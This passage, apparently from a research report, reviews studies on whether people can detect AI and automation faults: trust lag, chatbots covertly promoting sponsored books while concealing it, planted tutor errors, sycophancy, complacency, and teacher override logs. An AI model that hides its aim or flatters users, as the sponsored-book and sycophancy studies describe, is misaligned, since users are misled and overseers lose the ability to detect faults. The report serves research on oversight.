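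In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) measured beliefs more directly. In three experiments, 260 students classified ships on a display with the help of an automated adviser. After every decision, they learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The adviser's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 decisions and then recovered. On average, the students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true reliability and never fully reached it.

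Some lag is unavoidable. One of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues compare is the delta rule, in which a person corrects her estimate by a fraction α of her latest error:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose reliability falls from 90% to 70%. With α at 0.1, the estimate takes about seven decisions on average to cover half the distance, and with α at 0.3 it takes two. But the faster learner's estimate also jumps around more when nothing has changed, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points against 7 for the slower learner. She would catch a real drop sooner and raise more false alarms, and no choice of α avoids the trade.

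These students got prompt feedback on every decision, an advantage that a teacher mostly lacks, but even that may not be enough. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants also got immediate feedback, but their trust declined in both groups rather than following the automation's reliability as it changed from block to block.

### A hidden aim from the start

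A shopping experiment comes closest to testing whether users can detect a wrong goal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle title to receive afterwards. Some used a search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, and promoted those books in different ways.

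| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias. Most of the low scores come from readers who noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of readers reported any bias when the chatbot was told to persuade, and 14.6% when it was also told to hide this. Readers who did notice could usually tell what the chatbot was promoting, since 80.1% of the books they named in the first case and 68.0% in the second were sponsored. For the two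 versions that only changed the order of the books, even readers who suspected something did little better than guessing at which books the chatbot favoured.

Concealment also made the chatbot less persuasive, which is mildly reassuring for overseers because a system that hides its aim may have to pursue it less effectively. But 40.7% is still about twice what chance would produce.

Readers were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page. When the researchers offered readers a dollar in place of their chosen book, those the chatbot had steered kept the book about as often as everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, about five percentage points fewer kept theirs. Real people were content with a recommender that had an undisclosed sponsor, much as Carroll and colleagues' simulated users were content with one that had changed their tastes.

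Salvi and colleagues promoted some books in every version, so their results include hits but no false-alarm rate, and sensitivity can't be calculated. Each participant also made only one choice and, to see the bias, had to guess what an impartial chatbot would have recommended. Someone who used the same chatbot for a year might see a pattern that isn't visible in one purchase.

### Planted errors in a chatbot tutor

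Students who use a chatbot as a tutor are its first overseers, because they see every answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could check its answers against an online textbook and the internet. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage its use.

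Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from the lead researcher's university. Learners who were shown the errors got 25–30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who were not. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may account for part of the gap. Some learners may also have noticed an error without reporting it, so the 15% figure may understate how many noticed.

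The interviews suggest two reasons learners missed so many errors. Some checked an answer only when it conflicted with something they already knew, which is reasonable for an expert but not for a beginner. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. People who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often, while non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience reported fewer. A teacher could have spotted these errors immediately but would not normally be reading the conversation.

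*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) placed an AI tool's mistakes on either easy or hard tasks and found no significant difference in how much participants relied on the tool. The researchers had expected the more obvious mistakes, those on easy tasks, to put people off more.

### Tutors and non-tutors judging praise

Knowing the subject should help an overseer, and *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors recruited online. Participants read what a tutor had said to a student after a maths problem and decided whether it was effective praise. Guidelines shown at the start explained that effective praise is specific and credits effort over ability. In most conditions, participants also saw GPT-4's verdict, either alone or with a written reason, highlighting of the relevant words, or both.

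The AI was wrong on 4 of the 20 responses in each condition. Following a wrong verdict counts as over-reliance, and going against a right one counts as under-reliance. Counting rejected wrong verdicts as hits and rejected right ones as false alarms gives these rates:

| What participants saw | Hits, tutors | Hits, non-tutors | False alarms, tutors | False alarms, non-tutors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
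| No AI verdict | 48.4% | 46.4% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 34.0% | 24.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and written reason | 25.0% | 20.3% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 34.6% | 20.8% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict, reason and highlighting | 28.2% | 16.1% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Participants in the first row saw no verdict, and the figures are how often their own judgement differed from the verdict the AI would have shown.

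The tutors caught more of the AI's mistakes than the non-tutors did, but they also rejected more of its correct verdicts. With the verdict alone, d′ was about 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the non-tutors, so the two groups were about equally able to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and the tutors were just readier to object. Seeing the verdict first made people worse at spotting when it was wrong, as the first two rows show. When people worked unaided, their disagreements with the AI gave a d′ of about 0.63 for the tutors and 0.67 for the non-tutors. These values are calculated from group averages, with only four wrong verdicts per person in each condition, so small differences between rows mean little.

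Because the AI was usually right, participants' habit of agreeing with it improved their accuracy. Non-tutors averaged 74–77% correct with its help and tutors 70–73%, compared with 71% and 70% unaided. In a later summary of the work, *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, Chen compares the human-AI pairs with an AI-only accuracy of 88%, which was the model's score on the full collection of responses. The fairer comparison is 80%, the accuracy the researchers set for the responses participants saw. Both groups scored below that too.

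The tutors' scepticism lowered their accuracy by a few points while the AI worked well, but it could have made them the more accurate group if the AI had drifted. If participants had kept rejecting right and wrong verdicts at the same rates as when they saw only the verdict, the tutors would have been more accurate whenever the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. Their scepticism would help less with a subtle fault, because they rejected more of the right verdicts as well as more of the wrong ones.

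Chen and colleagues treat the tutors' overrides of correct verdicts as mistakes, and most of them probably were. But two senior tutors set the correct answers, with a learning scientist settling their disagreements, so some of the overrides may have been defensible opinions about praise. The researchers also arranged for the first five verdicts in each condition to be right so that participants would not lose confidence early, which may have encouraged both groups to follow the AI.

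Liu finds a similar trade-off in a study where 244 people judged art with an AI's help. On the five cases where the advice was misleading, their accuracy fell from 51.2% before they saw it to 34.0% afterwards. The people who were least misled on those cases tended to do worse on the cases where the advice was right. Misleading advice reduced accuracy less among dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience, from 51.0% to 43.9%, but their task was so different that experience may not be the reason.

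Human–AI pairs in this literature often do worse than the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human–AI combinations performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and combinations tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner. The tutoring study fits this pattern, since the AI was the better judge of praise. For oversight, however, average accuracy across all cases is the wrong measure, because a teacher who slightly lowers accuracy while the software works could still be worth having if she catches its failures.

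### Complacency

An overseer can also miss a fault because she has stopped looking, which psychologists call automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual definition, which is that someone monitoring an automated system checks it less often than she should and performance suffers as a result.

The classic demonstration is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. The problem disappeared when participants only had to watch the gauges.

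Later work has mostly found that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

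This is a problem for anyone watching for drift. A teacher whose tutoring program has worked steadily for two terms has had the same experience as the constant-reliability group, and she has to teach a class while monitoring it. Unlike those participants, she may also have grown bored with the dashboard.

### Why explanations can make detection worse

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it helps people to see how a model makes its predictions. The model predicted the prices of New York apartments. Some participants could see how it weighted each feature, and others saw only its prediction. People who saw a simple model's weights were better at anticipating what it would predict. But when the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct it. The researchers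 suggested that the extra information had overloaded them, which may have kept them from noticing that the apartment was unusual.

A second problem is that people trust an answer more when it comes with an explanation, even if the answer is wrong. In the praise experiment, written reasons led people to reject fewer verdicts, whether right or wrong. Sensitivity hardly changed, at about 0.34 for tutors and 0.37 for non-tutors, so the reasons mainly made people more likely to agree. Participants also spent 10 to 13 seconds on each response with any kind of explanation, compared with about 6 or 7 seconds with the verdict alone, without a significant gain in accuracy.

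A pleasant manner can sway users as a reason can. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people working with a language model rated agreeable versions higher for respect and satisfaction than an objective version, although the agreeable versions were substantially less accurate when users pushed back. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people described a flattering AI as objective or unbiased about as often as a non-flattering one (7% and 8% of their written reflections). Both results cast doubt on audits that rely on asking users whether a system seems fair.

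Third, the explanation may not show the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to depend on irrelevant cues and tested whether common explanation methods revealed that dependence. The methods were of little use to someone who did not already know which cue to look for, especially when the cue was something like a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to cues the model did not use. A person relying on such explanations could miss a real fault and report one that did not exist.

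In the earlier tutoring example, a dashboard could likewise explain accurately that three right answers in a row had raised the system's estimate for a student to 98%, without revealing that the calculation used the wrong guess rate. To help overseers notice the error, the explanation would have to show the guess rate next to the number of options in each question.

### What has helped

The most promising approach is to make people judge for themselves before they see the system's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on three forms of this "cognitive forcing", which were showing advice only on request, asking for a decision first, and making people wait for the advice. These reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. The praise experiment also supports this approach, because people's unaided judgements were a better guide to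 the AI's mistakes than their judgements after seeing its verdict. Similarly, a teacher could list the students she thinks have mastered a skill before she opens the dashboard, then look into the cases where her list and the dashboard differ.

Telling people how good the system is can also help. In a lie-detection task, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found that people who did not know an AI's accuracy overestimated it when it was low or middling, and that they relied on the AI less once they learned the true figure. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence in each answer helped people follow correct answers and ignore wrong ones, whereas showing its past performance probably increased reliance on wrong answers. Both remedies depend on the published number still being correct. If the system has drifted and become less accurate, last year's accuracy figure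 would falsely reassure people.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to a chatbot tutor in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors involving logical fallacies, which fits the idea that long answers overload people. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning attached to every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong, so it can only make people warier of all answers.

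Other measures improved detection or self-assessment without improving decisions. The warning and labels in the book experiment doubled the detection score, but more than half of the readers who saw them still chose a sponsored book. In a logic task that Liu re-analysed, a tutorial made participants who had misjudged their own performance better at assessing it, but their accuracy on cases with misleading advice stayed about the same.

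### From the laboratory to a school year

Faults were far more common in these experiments than they probably are in many real products. The AI in the praise experiment was wrong a fifth of the time. By comparison, *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 6.99% of 2,389 pieces of feedback that a language model wrote on a mock statistics exam. KRDO, a local news outlet, reported on a trial in which an AI tutor made five factual errors in 3,617 messages.

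The base-rate problem arises here too. If tutors had the same hit and false-alarm rates as those who saw only the verdict, about three in ten of their objections would be correct when 20% of the verdicts are wrong. This would fall to one in nine at an error rate of 7%, and to about one in 440 at the rate in the KRDO report. Tutors would no doubt object less as errors became rarer, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer of the errors that remained.

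The sessions were also short, which may have made participants look worse than real overseers would. A teacher who has used the same program for three years knows what a normal week looks like, whereas the people comparing face-recognition models had eight trials. But the experiments on changing reliability used sudden and often large shifts, and participants still adjusted slowly. Real drift may happen gradually over months. Most of the other experiments used systems that did not change, so they measured whether people catch individual mistakes, which is only part of noticing that a goal has shifted.

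Payment could have influenced the results in either direction. Paid participants have little reason to care whether a stranger's praise was effective, whereas a teacher cares about her students. But participants also had only one task, with no interruptions from students, and some earned a bonus for reporting errors. The learners who caught about 15% of a chatbot's mistakes worked under conditions that most classrooms do not offer.

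## Log records: teachers overriding an algebra tutor

Teachers who use a tutoring program in class oversee it for a whole year, and the software logs each time they override it. In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni and colleagues used such logs to study how teachers overrode Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, an earlier version of MATHia.

From 2007 to 2010, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran the trial that produced the logs (Sales and Pane, 2018). The researchers matched 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states on background characteristics, then randomly assigned some to use Carnegie Learning's textbooks and software while the rest kept their existing algebra course. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second. Teachers received four days of training as part of the standard package, according to *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor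 Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary by the trial's funder, the Institute of Education Sciences. Otherwise schools got only the support an ordinary customer would get, so the logs should reflect typical use.

Israni and colleagues kept the 18 high schools in the software group where at least 80% of students appeared in the logs in both years. This left 4,460 students in six of the states. Alabama was not represented because only its middle schools took part.

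### How students left a section

A student could leave a section in four ways. The software decided two of them, mastery and promotion. In the third, which the researchers call reassignment, her teacher moved her to an earlier or later section before she had mastered the current one. In the fourth, she stopped using the software partway through a section, for instance because the semester ended.

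| How the section ended | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| Promotion by the software without mastery | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| Reassignment by the teacher | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| End of use | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Total sections | 133,813 | 98,805 |

Reassignment was the only override available to an individual teacher. Teachers used it about once in every 124 sections in year one and once in every 48 in year two. For each reassignment, the software promoted students without mastery 16 times in year one and seven times in year two.

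Reassignment rates differed between states. In Texas, 3% of sections ended in reassignment in year one and 14% in year two, while in Louisiana the figure stayed below 0.1%. Texas students worked on less than 9% of all sections in year two but accounted for about 60% of reassignments.

A low override rate could mean that teachers nearly always agreed with the software, that they weren't watching, or that they left it to promote stuck students by itself. To learn more, Israni and colleagues looked at which students teachers moved, when they moved them and where they sent them.

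### Correcting errors or keeping to a timetable

A teacher who noticed when the software had misjudged a student would probably move that student alone, at any point in the year, while a teacher keeping to a timetable would tend to move many students together to whatever the class needed next.

Israni and colleagues modeled the chance that a section ends in reassignment as depending on the state, school, classroom, student and unit (a group of sections on one topic). They then estimated how much of the variation each factor accounted for.

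| Source of variation | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| School | 30% | 43% |
| State | 20% | 21% |
| Unit | 16% | 14% |
| Classroom | 7% | 6% |
| Student | 3% | 1% |

None of these factors explains the remaining 24% and 15% of the variation. The school a student attended mattered much more than who she was or which class she was in. Israni and colleagues conclude that although teachers make the decision, state or school policies appear largely to determine it.

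The exact shares may be off because the paper gives the model's residual variance as π/3, while the standard logistic distribution has a variance of π²/3. If the calculations also used π/3, correcting them lowers the school shares to about 20% and 33%, though schools remain the largest of the five sources. The student share measures whether teachers moved the same students repeatedly. A one-time correction of a misjudgement would count towards the unexplained remainder instead, so such corrections could be more common than the student shares of 3% and 1% suggest.

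The timing of the overrides suggests that the school calendar influenced them. In year one, 92% of reassignments came between January and June, and in year two 66% did. Pressure from upcoming state exams could explain this, but so could teachers gradually learning to use the feature. The monthly rate began year two about where it had ended year one, as expected if teachers had learned, and rose again from February. Most of Kentucky's reassignments were in May. In Michigan in year two, 245 of 275 came before January, mainly in September and October. There is no obvious reason why the software's errors would cluster in different months in different states.

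Teachers also moved students in groups. In Texas, teachers reassigned several classmates from the same section on the same day much more often in year two. In Michigan that year, some teachers moved nearly everyone out of certain sections. In 65% of the state's reassignments, at least three-quarters of the student's classmates either had to leave the same section at some point or never worked on it. In about 40% of reassignments across Texas, Kentucky and Michigan, at least three-quarters of the student's classmates had already finished the section, which suggests that the teacher was helping an individual student catch up.

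Teachers most often moved students to the next unit, which received 52% of reassigned students in year one and 24% in year two. Only 2% of reassignments in year one and 8% in year two were to an earlier unit. Yet a teacher would have to send students back to correct, within the software, a fault like the wrong guess rate in the earlier example, which led the software to pass students who had not learned a skill. Even some of the backward moves look planned, such as the 44 in year two from the unit on the Pythagorean theorem to an earlier one on exponents.

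The closest these logs come to showing teachers finding fault with the tutor involves poor material. In year two, 76% of the students whom teachers moved out of a probability section went to another section of the same unit, and all of these students had been in one of the unit's first three sections, out of seven. The teachers may have wanted to teach probability but disliked how those sections taught it.

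Most of the overrides therefore look more like scheduling than error detection. Scheduling can be good oversight, but it requires little monitoring. A teacher who knows in August which topics the spring exam will test can plan the override without observing how the software behaves.

In year two, some schools in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan made such changes in advance by asking for customised courses that reordered or left out units, usually to fit state standards, testing schedules or local teaching plans. Texas switched to these courses almost entirely. Yet 3% of sections in customised Algebra I courses ended in reassignment, compared with 1.4% in the standard course, so customising did not remove the demand for overrides. Israni and colleagues suggest that some schools and teachers may have been sceptical of the company's standards in general.

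### The effect on test scores

Israni and colleagues compared the final algebra scores of students whom teachers had reassigned at least once with those of their classmates. They adjusted for pretest scores, race, sex, grade, special-education and gifted status, English as a second language, and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch. The reassigned students scored 0.15 standard deviations lower, with a 95% margin of error of 0.06. That difference would put an otherwise average student at about the 44th percentile.

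Harm did not clearly increase with the number of overrides. The estimates were −0.15 for one reassignment, −0.16 for two, −0.08 for three and −0.14 for four or more. Few students had more than two, and the margins of error for three and for four or more are larger than the estimates. The estimates look roughly flat, as one might expect if reassignment were mainly a sign that a student was already struggling, but they are too imprecise to confirm that pattern.

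The result is hard to interpret mainly because teachers chose which students to move. If a student falls behind in January, her teacher is more likely to move her, but she is also more likely to do badly on the final test either way. Her pretest score can't reflect this problem because she took the pretest before she fell behind.

The researchers therefore calculated how much an unmeasured difference between students could affect their estimate. If they had missed a factor that predicted both reassignment and final scores as strongly as the pretest did, the margin would grow from 0.06 to 0.14, and the effect could lie anywhere between −0.29 and −0.01. If the missed factor were only as strong as their next-best predictors, the margin would be 0.07. They conclude there is good reason to believe that confounding doesn't explain the whole difference.

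That conclusion is reasonable if the missing factor is weak. But falling behind during the year could plausibly predict the final score as well as a pretest does, and a factor only slightly stronger than the pretest would widen the interval enough to include zero. The pretest was also missing for about 15% of students.

Because the comparison is between classmates, it also leaves out some of the most common overrides, those in which the teacher reassigned the whole class. The figure of −0.15 therefore describes selective moves, such as pushing a student on to catch up, and gives little information about moving a whole class to an exam topic. Across the whole sample, without comparing within classes, students with more reassignments gained more between the pretest and the final test. That could be because teachers reassigned more in classes that were doing well for other reasons.

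The trial used TerraNova, a commercial algebra exam. A teacher who moved students to topics on her state's exam might have raised their scores on that exam but lowered their TerraNova scores.

The estimated effect also varied between classrooms, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Reassignment had a negative effect in most classrooms but helped in some, about one in five if the effects follow a normal curve centred on −0.15. Teachers in those classrooms may have chosen better moments to intervene, but Israni and colleagues note that those classes may also have had different kinds of students.

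### Better results in the year with more overrides

The trial's main result seems to favour the teachers. In year one, scores in schools with the software did not differ significantly from those in the control schools. In year two, high schools with the software scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, which the Institute of Education Sciences equates to moving a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), a US government review by the What Works Clearinghouse, finds that the trial meets the clearinghouse's standards without reservations.

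Yet schools followed the software's design less closely in year two. The median student used it for 24 hours, down from 33 in year one, and worked on 228 problems, down from 309, but covered ten units, up from nine. Customised courses became more common, a smaller share of sections ended in mastery, and the rate of reassignment more than doubled. On an optimistic reading, teachers may have learned which of the software's decisions to ignore.

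But the trial randomised the whole curriculum, including textbooks, rather than the overrides. In the second year, the students were new and the schools had a year's experience with the material. Teachers overrode only 2% of sections, while customised courses changed what whole schools studied. Any of these could have contributed to the improvement, and two years are too few to separate their effects.

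The trial's result and the estimated harm from reassignment can both be true. The trial compared schools that had the curriculum with schools that didn't, while the reassignment estimate compares students in the same class. The software could have raised average scores by 0.2 even if overrides held some students back.

Mastery may also be the wrong standard for judging an override. Sales and Pane (2019), in *The role of mastery learning in an intelligent tutoring system*, used the same trial to ask whether the software helped less when students tended to move on without mastering sections. They inferred this tendency with a statistical model because it can't be observed directly. They found that the software may have helped more when it promoted students, or moved them on without mastery, more often. Promotion itself may not be the reason, since those students also differed in educational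 strength and other respects. Still, a teacher who moves a student on before the software considers her ready is not necessarily making a mistake.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by randomising the overrides, for example by carrying out some of teachers' requests at once and delaying others, though teachers might reasonably object to the delays. Researchers have randomised the mastery rule in ALEKS, another adaptive learning system. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* compares how often students learned topics, and how well they retained them, under different thresholds.

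### What override logs leave out

Even a perfect estimate of whether overrides help would not show how well teachers detect errors. Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which of the software's decisions were wrong, including those the teacher left alone, and the logs contain no independent judgement of the decisions.

For any assumed error rate, the reassignment counts limit the share of errors that teachers could have corrected through the software. If the software misjudged 5% of sections, an invented figure, it would have misjudged about 4,940 in year two. Even if each of that year's 2,042 reassignments had corrected a different error, teachers would have corrected at most 41% of the errors this way. At the same error rate, the maximum for year one would have been 16%. The true shares would be lower if many reassignments were for scheduling.

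A teacher may also notice an error without using the override. She might reteach the skill at the board, give the student a worksheet, or do nothing because the lesson is about to end. None of these appears in the log as a reassignment. When she does override, the log records the move but not her reason, so the entry is the same whether she thinks the student already knows the material, thinks the student is stuck, or needs to prepare students for an exam. Israni and colleagues had to infer teachers' motives from when they made the moves and what classmates were doing.

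No one planted a fault in the software during the trial. New releases produced three closely related variants of the standard course, but none is known to have made the software's decisions worse, so there is no date after which an alert teacher should have started objecting. The logs also had no records for 164 students in the 18 schools, and the researchers could not tell whether those students had never used the software or their data had gone missing.

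Some log studies from 2025 and 2026 cover related choices by teachers. *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (2026) examined when teachers help students who are using tutoring software, and included interviews with nine teachers, six of whom had used MATHia in class. Helping differs from overriding because the software's decision stands. But the study's data had a similar gap. They did not directly record cues, such as raised hands or facial expressions, that might have prompted the teacher to step in.

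*When the Finish Line Moves* uses logs from a maths platform where teachers choose whether students get a similar problem after a mistake. That choice configures the software but doesn't reverse one of its decisions. *AI-driven formative assessment and adaptive learning in data-science education* (2025) describes a course system that suggests a path for each learner and lets instructors change it by hand, which is closer to reassignment. The presence of that control doesn't show how often instructors use it or whether they use it to correct errors.

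Logs may not show whether a lesson was taking place. *Cross-Subject Predictive Validity for Learning Outcomes of Delayed Start Behavior* (2026) used 3.6 million logged actions by 711 seventh-grade students on i-Ready, an adaptive maths program. Most such platforms don't explicitly record class sessions, so the researchers inferred them, counting work as classwork when more than five students from the same class were active during school hours. In data like these, a teacher who didn't challenge a student's path through the software may have approved of it, missed a problem or not been there.

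## Field studies of teachers and tutors overseeing software

Researchers who follow a teacher through a term can ask her why she left the software's decisions alone. Few have done so, and they followed small groups. They did not plant faults in the software to see who would catch them, but in one study the researchers changed how an assistant behaved partway through the term, which gives some idea of what overseers notice.

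### Eight tutors and a statistics assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed the eight tutors of a university statistics course in Germany over a three-month lecture period. Students worked through weekly exercises with a chatbot called ALA. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations between ALA and students every week and write feedback on how ALA should have behaved.

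These tutors read conversations that had already ended, so they could not stop a bad answer, but the course team could use their feedback to revise ALA. Most lay overseers, by contrast, can override single outputs but have no direct way to get the system changed. The course's 159 students had 2,493 interactions with ALA. If each interaction was a separate conversation, and the tutors reviewed the minimum for 12 weeks without overlapping, they covered 480 of them, or about 19%.

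All eight tutors were advanced students in computing or related fields, so they had more technical background than most teachers. But they saw ALA only through its conversations, and they rated their own understanding of large language models at an average of 3.25 out of 5.

One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings without joining the discussion. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and attended workshops after six and twelve weeks, where they wrote down their experiences and sorted them into themes in groups of four. None of the researchers taught the course, so the tutors could complain fairly freely. After the first workshop, the researchers designed six changes and introduced them in week nine.

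| Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Tutors choose what to review, for example by length | Seven tutors valued the control it gave them |
| Peer sharing | Tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | One said it created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Tutors receive comments on their own feedback | One valued it but wanted comments more often |
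| Save for later | Tutors mark a conversation to return to | One used it to take cases to colleagues |
| Student messaging | Tutors write to the student in a conversation | One used it to send feedback about ALA instead |
| New instructions for ALA | Tutors see their feedback take effect | They remained unsure whether it mattered |

### Who noticed the new instructions

For the last of these changes, the researchers used recurring themes in the tutors' feedback to revise ALA's system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives with every conversation. The new instructions were mainly to keep explanations of context short and to give away less in hints.

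Faas and colleagues do not report whether anyone told the tutors about the new prompt. One tutor mentioned in a weekly meeting having noticed the change, but the researchers do not report how. Other comments were less positive. One tutor said that their feedback did not continuously lead to "actual improvements in the responses of ALA", and another said that its effect was "not always so visible". At the final workshop, a third asked whether their reviews would "be valued and considered" in improving the assistant, although the researchers had already used them for that.

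Nobody asked each tutor whether ALA had changed, and some may have noticed without mentioning it, so this result is not a hit rate of one in eight. Faas and colleagues write that by the second workshop the tutors had experienced the change and were clearer about the purpose of their work, so several may have known of the change, either from ALA's answers or because someone had told them. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because nobody asked the tutors in week seven, when ALA had not changed, whether it had. The filter arrived at the same time as the change, so a tutor who saw shorter explanations might have been choosing shorter conversations.

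Each tutor also had only a small sample to read, roughly 15 conversations at the required rate in the three or so weeks left of the course. Suppose, as an invented example, that ALA had explained too much in 60% of conversations. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the teacher's checks, a tutor would need about 16 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%, and about 67 for a fall to 45%. The eight tutors together had to review about 120, enough to detect either fall, but only if they pooled their observations and agreed on what counted as explaining too much.

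The tutors also knew which features of ALA's answers to watch, because the new prompt addressed their own complaints. Overseers of a drifting system would lack this advantage. If the researchers had changed something that no tutor had commented on, the tutors would have had less reason to look for it.

### No agreed standard for a good answer

The tutors did not agree on what counted as a good answer. At the first weekly meeting after they learned of the task, they complained about the lack of guidance, and one later described the feedback as "like giving an opinion". By the final workshop they saw this as a problem for the whole group. One said tutors "really don't know what exactly is the goal for the AI". Another realised that they had seen something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in the next.

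Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this. An interface can show tutors where they disagree and help them discuss it, but the teaching team or the provider has to decide what the assistant should do. Until they decide, no one can measure how well tutors catch errors. Suppose one tutor wants fuller hints, another wants shorter ones, and a revision of ALA shortens them. The first tutor would call the change drift and the second would call it a repair, and neither report could be scored as a hit or a false alarm. In the experiment on praise, by contrast, participants had guidelines that defined effective praise.

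The researchers also had to decide which of the tutors' comments to act on when they turned the feedback into one set of instructions. A tutor who disagreed with the majority could reasonably have concluded that the new ALA was worse.

### Boring work with invisible results

At the second workshop, all eight tutors described the task as repetitive. Over the study they called it "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore", and one no longer wanted to read the conversations. They mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings. In the laboratory studies of complacency, people stopped checking automation that seldom failed. ALA's tutors, by contrast, had plenty to comment on, but many of their comments repeated earlier ones.

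The tutors said the workload was manageable, but one called the reviewing "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. The tutors found reviewing worthwhile when they expected it to improve ALA for future students or when they learned something they could use in their teaching.

The filter helped because tutors could pick the conversations that interested them, but it may also have made their reviews less useful as an audit. Bad answers may be more or less common in the conversations tutors choose than in the rest, and tutors could miss a fault that occurs only in dull exchanges. A course could address this by assigning a few conversations at random and letting tutors choose the others. Some tutors wanted to group similar chats and comment on each group as a whole. Faas and colleagues also consider having overseers read summaries of whole groups, but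 note that the overseers would then depend on the summaries being accurate.

At the first workshop, seven of the eight tutors doubted that their feedback was having any effect. None of it had yet reached ALA, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before exposing students to changes based on it. After the changes in week nine, seven tutors gave higher questionnaire ratings for mastery, which covered how clear their goals were and how much feedback they got on their performance. Yet at the final workshop all eight still asked whether their work made a difference. Their feedback had changed ALA only once in three months, when the researchers rewrote its prompt. Faas and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in how the oversight was organised, and that a better interface cannot make up for it.

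The study can't show which change raised the mastery ratings, because all six were introduced together, there was no comparison group, and eight people are too few for a statistical test. The tutors' comments also didn't always match their ratings. Five welcomed the contact with colleagues that the new features allowed, but on the questionnaire all but one rated the task either as sociable as before or less sociable. Faas and colleagues suggest that having some contact may have made the tutors more aware of how little they had.

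Some tutors enjoyed learning from how ALA answered students. Faas and colleagues warn that if overseers learn from the system they are supposed to assess, their judgement could come to depend on it. A tutor who has picked up ALA's style of explaining is less likely to object to it, and if that style shifts slowly, the tutor's standard could shift with it.

### Four Dutch teachers and a lesson planner

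A Dutch project tracked whether teachers' trust in a planning tool for primary-school maths grew as they used it. In *The role of teacher-AI collaboration in curriculum adaptivity*, de Mooij, Vermeire and colleagues describe the tool, which was built into an adaptive program that the schools already used. It suggests how many lessons a topic needs, in what order to teach them, and which pupils should repeat material. Unlike in MATHia, only the suggestions a teacher approves take effect.

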